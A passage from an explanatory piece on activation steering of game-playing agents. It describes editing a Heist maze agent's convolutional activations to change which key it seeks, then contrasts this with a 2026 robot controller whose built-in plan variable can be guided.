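The cheese edits may change only the network's information about where the cheese is, not what the agent seeks. Later work on a maze agent with several goals comes closer to changing the goal itself. Researchers trained a smaller network on Heist, a game in which the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks and then reach a gem. When they tested it in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, the agent went for the blue key 93% of the time.

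The researchers added the same number to every activation in one convolutional layer. When they added 4.8, the agent took the green key 94% of the time, and when they subtracted 5.8, it took the red key 52% of the time. It could still find its way through the maze in both cases.

A uniform addition can work because the network uses the same channels for all the objects. Parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit have strongly negative activations, which rise towards zero as it collects the objects. Adding a positive number therefore makes the activations resemble a later stage of the game, when the agent already has the blue key and should look for the green one. The rest of the network then finds the route. Probes support this order. They identified the current object with up to 99.3% accuracy in the convolutional layers, but predicted the direction of movement best in a later layer,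 with 67.3% accuracy.

But the researchers couldn't predict which number would lead to which object. In the layer where the green-key edit worked well, no addition sent the agent to the gem more than about 3% of the time. Large additions can also produce activations that never occur in normal play. The researchers also ran a test using zero, which is within the normal range. They set the activations in three arms of the maze to zero, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time.

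### A built-in plan in a robot

As of 2026, the closest comparison between editing a plan and editing actions comes from robotics. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026) describes a robot controller that learned from demonstrations instead of reward. Its designers made it generate an explicit plan variable before the motor commands.

In one task, the robot could choose either of two objects, and the demonstrations were evenly split between them. Without guidance, it made the requested choice 41% of the time. When the researchers guided the plan, switching the request from one object to the other changed how often the robot chose a given object by 57 percentage points, out of 100 for complete control. They also applied opposing steering signals at the same time in 240 trials, and in every trial the plan determined which cube the robot went for.

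The paper's explanation is that the plan contains the decision explicitly, while the motor commands spread it over many dimensions and time steps. Changing a goal in a maze network has the same advantage over changing each step of a route. But the robot's designers built in the plan variable, so they knew where it was, whereas researchers who edit a game-playing agent first have to find the plan in the trained network.
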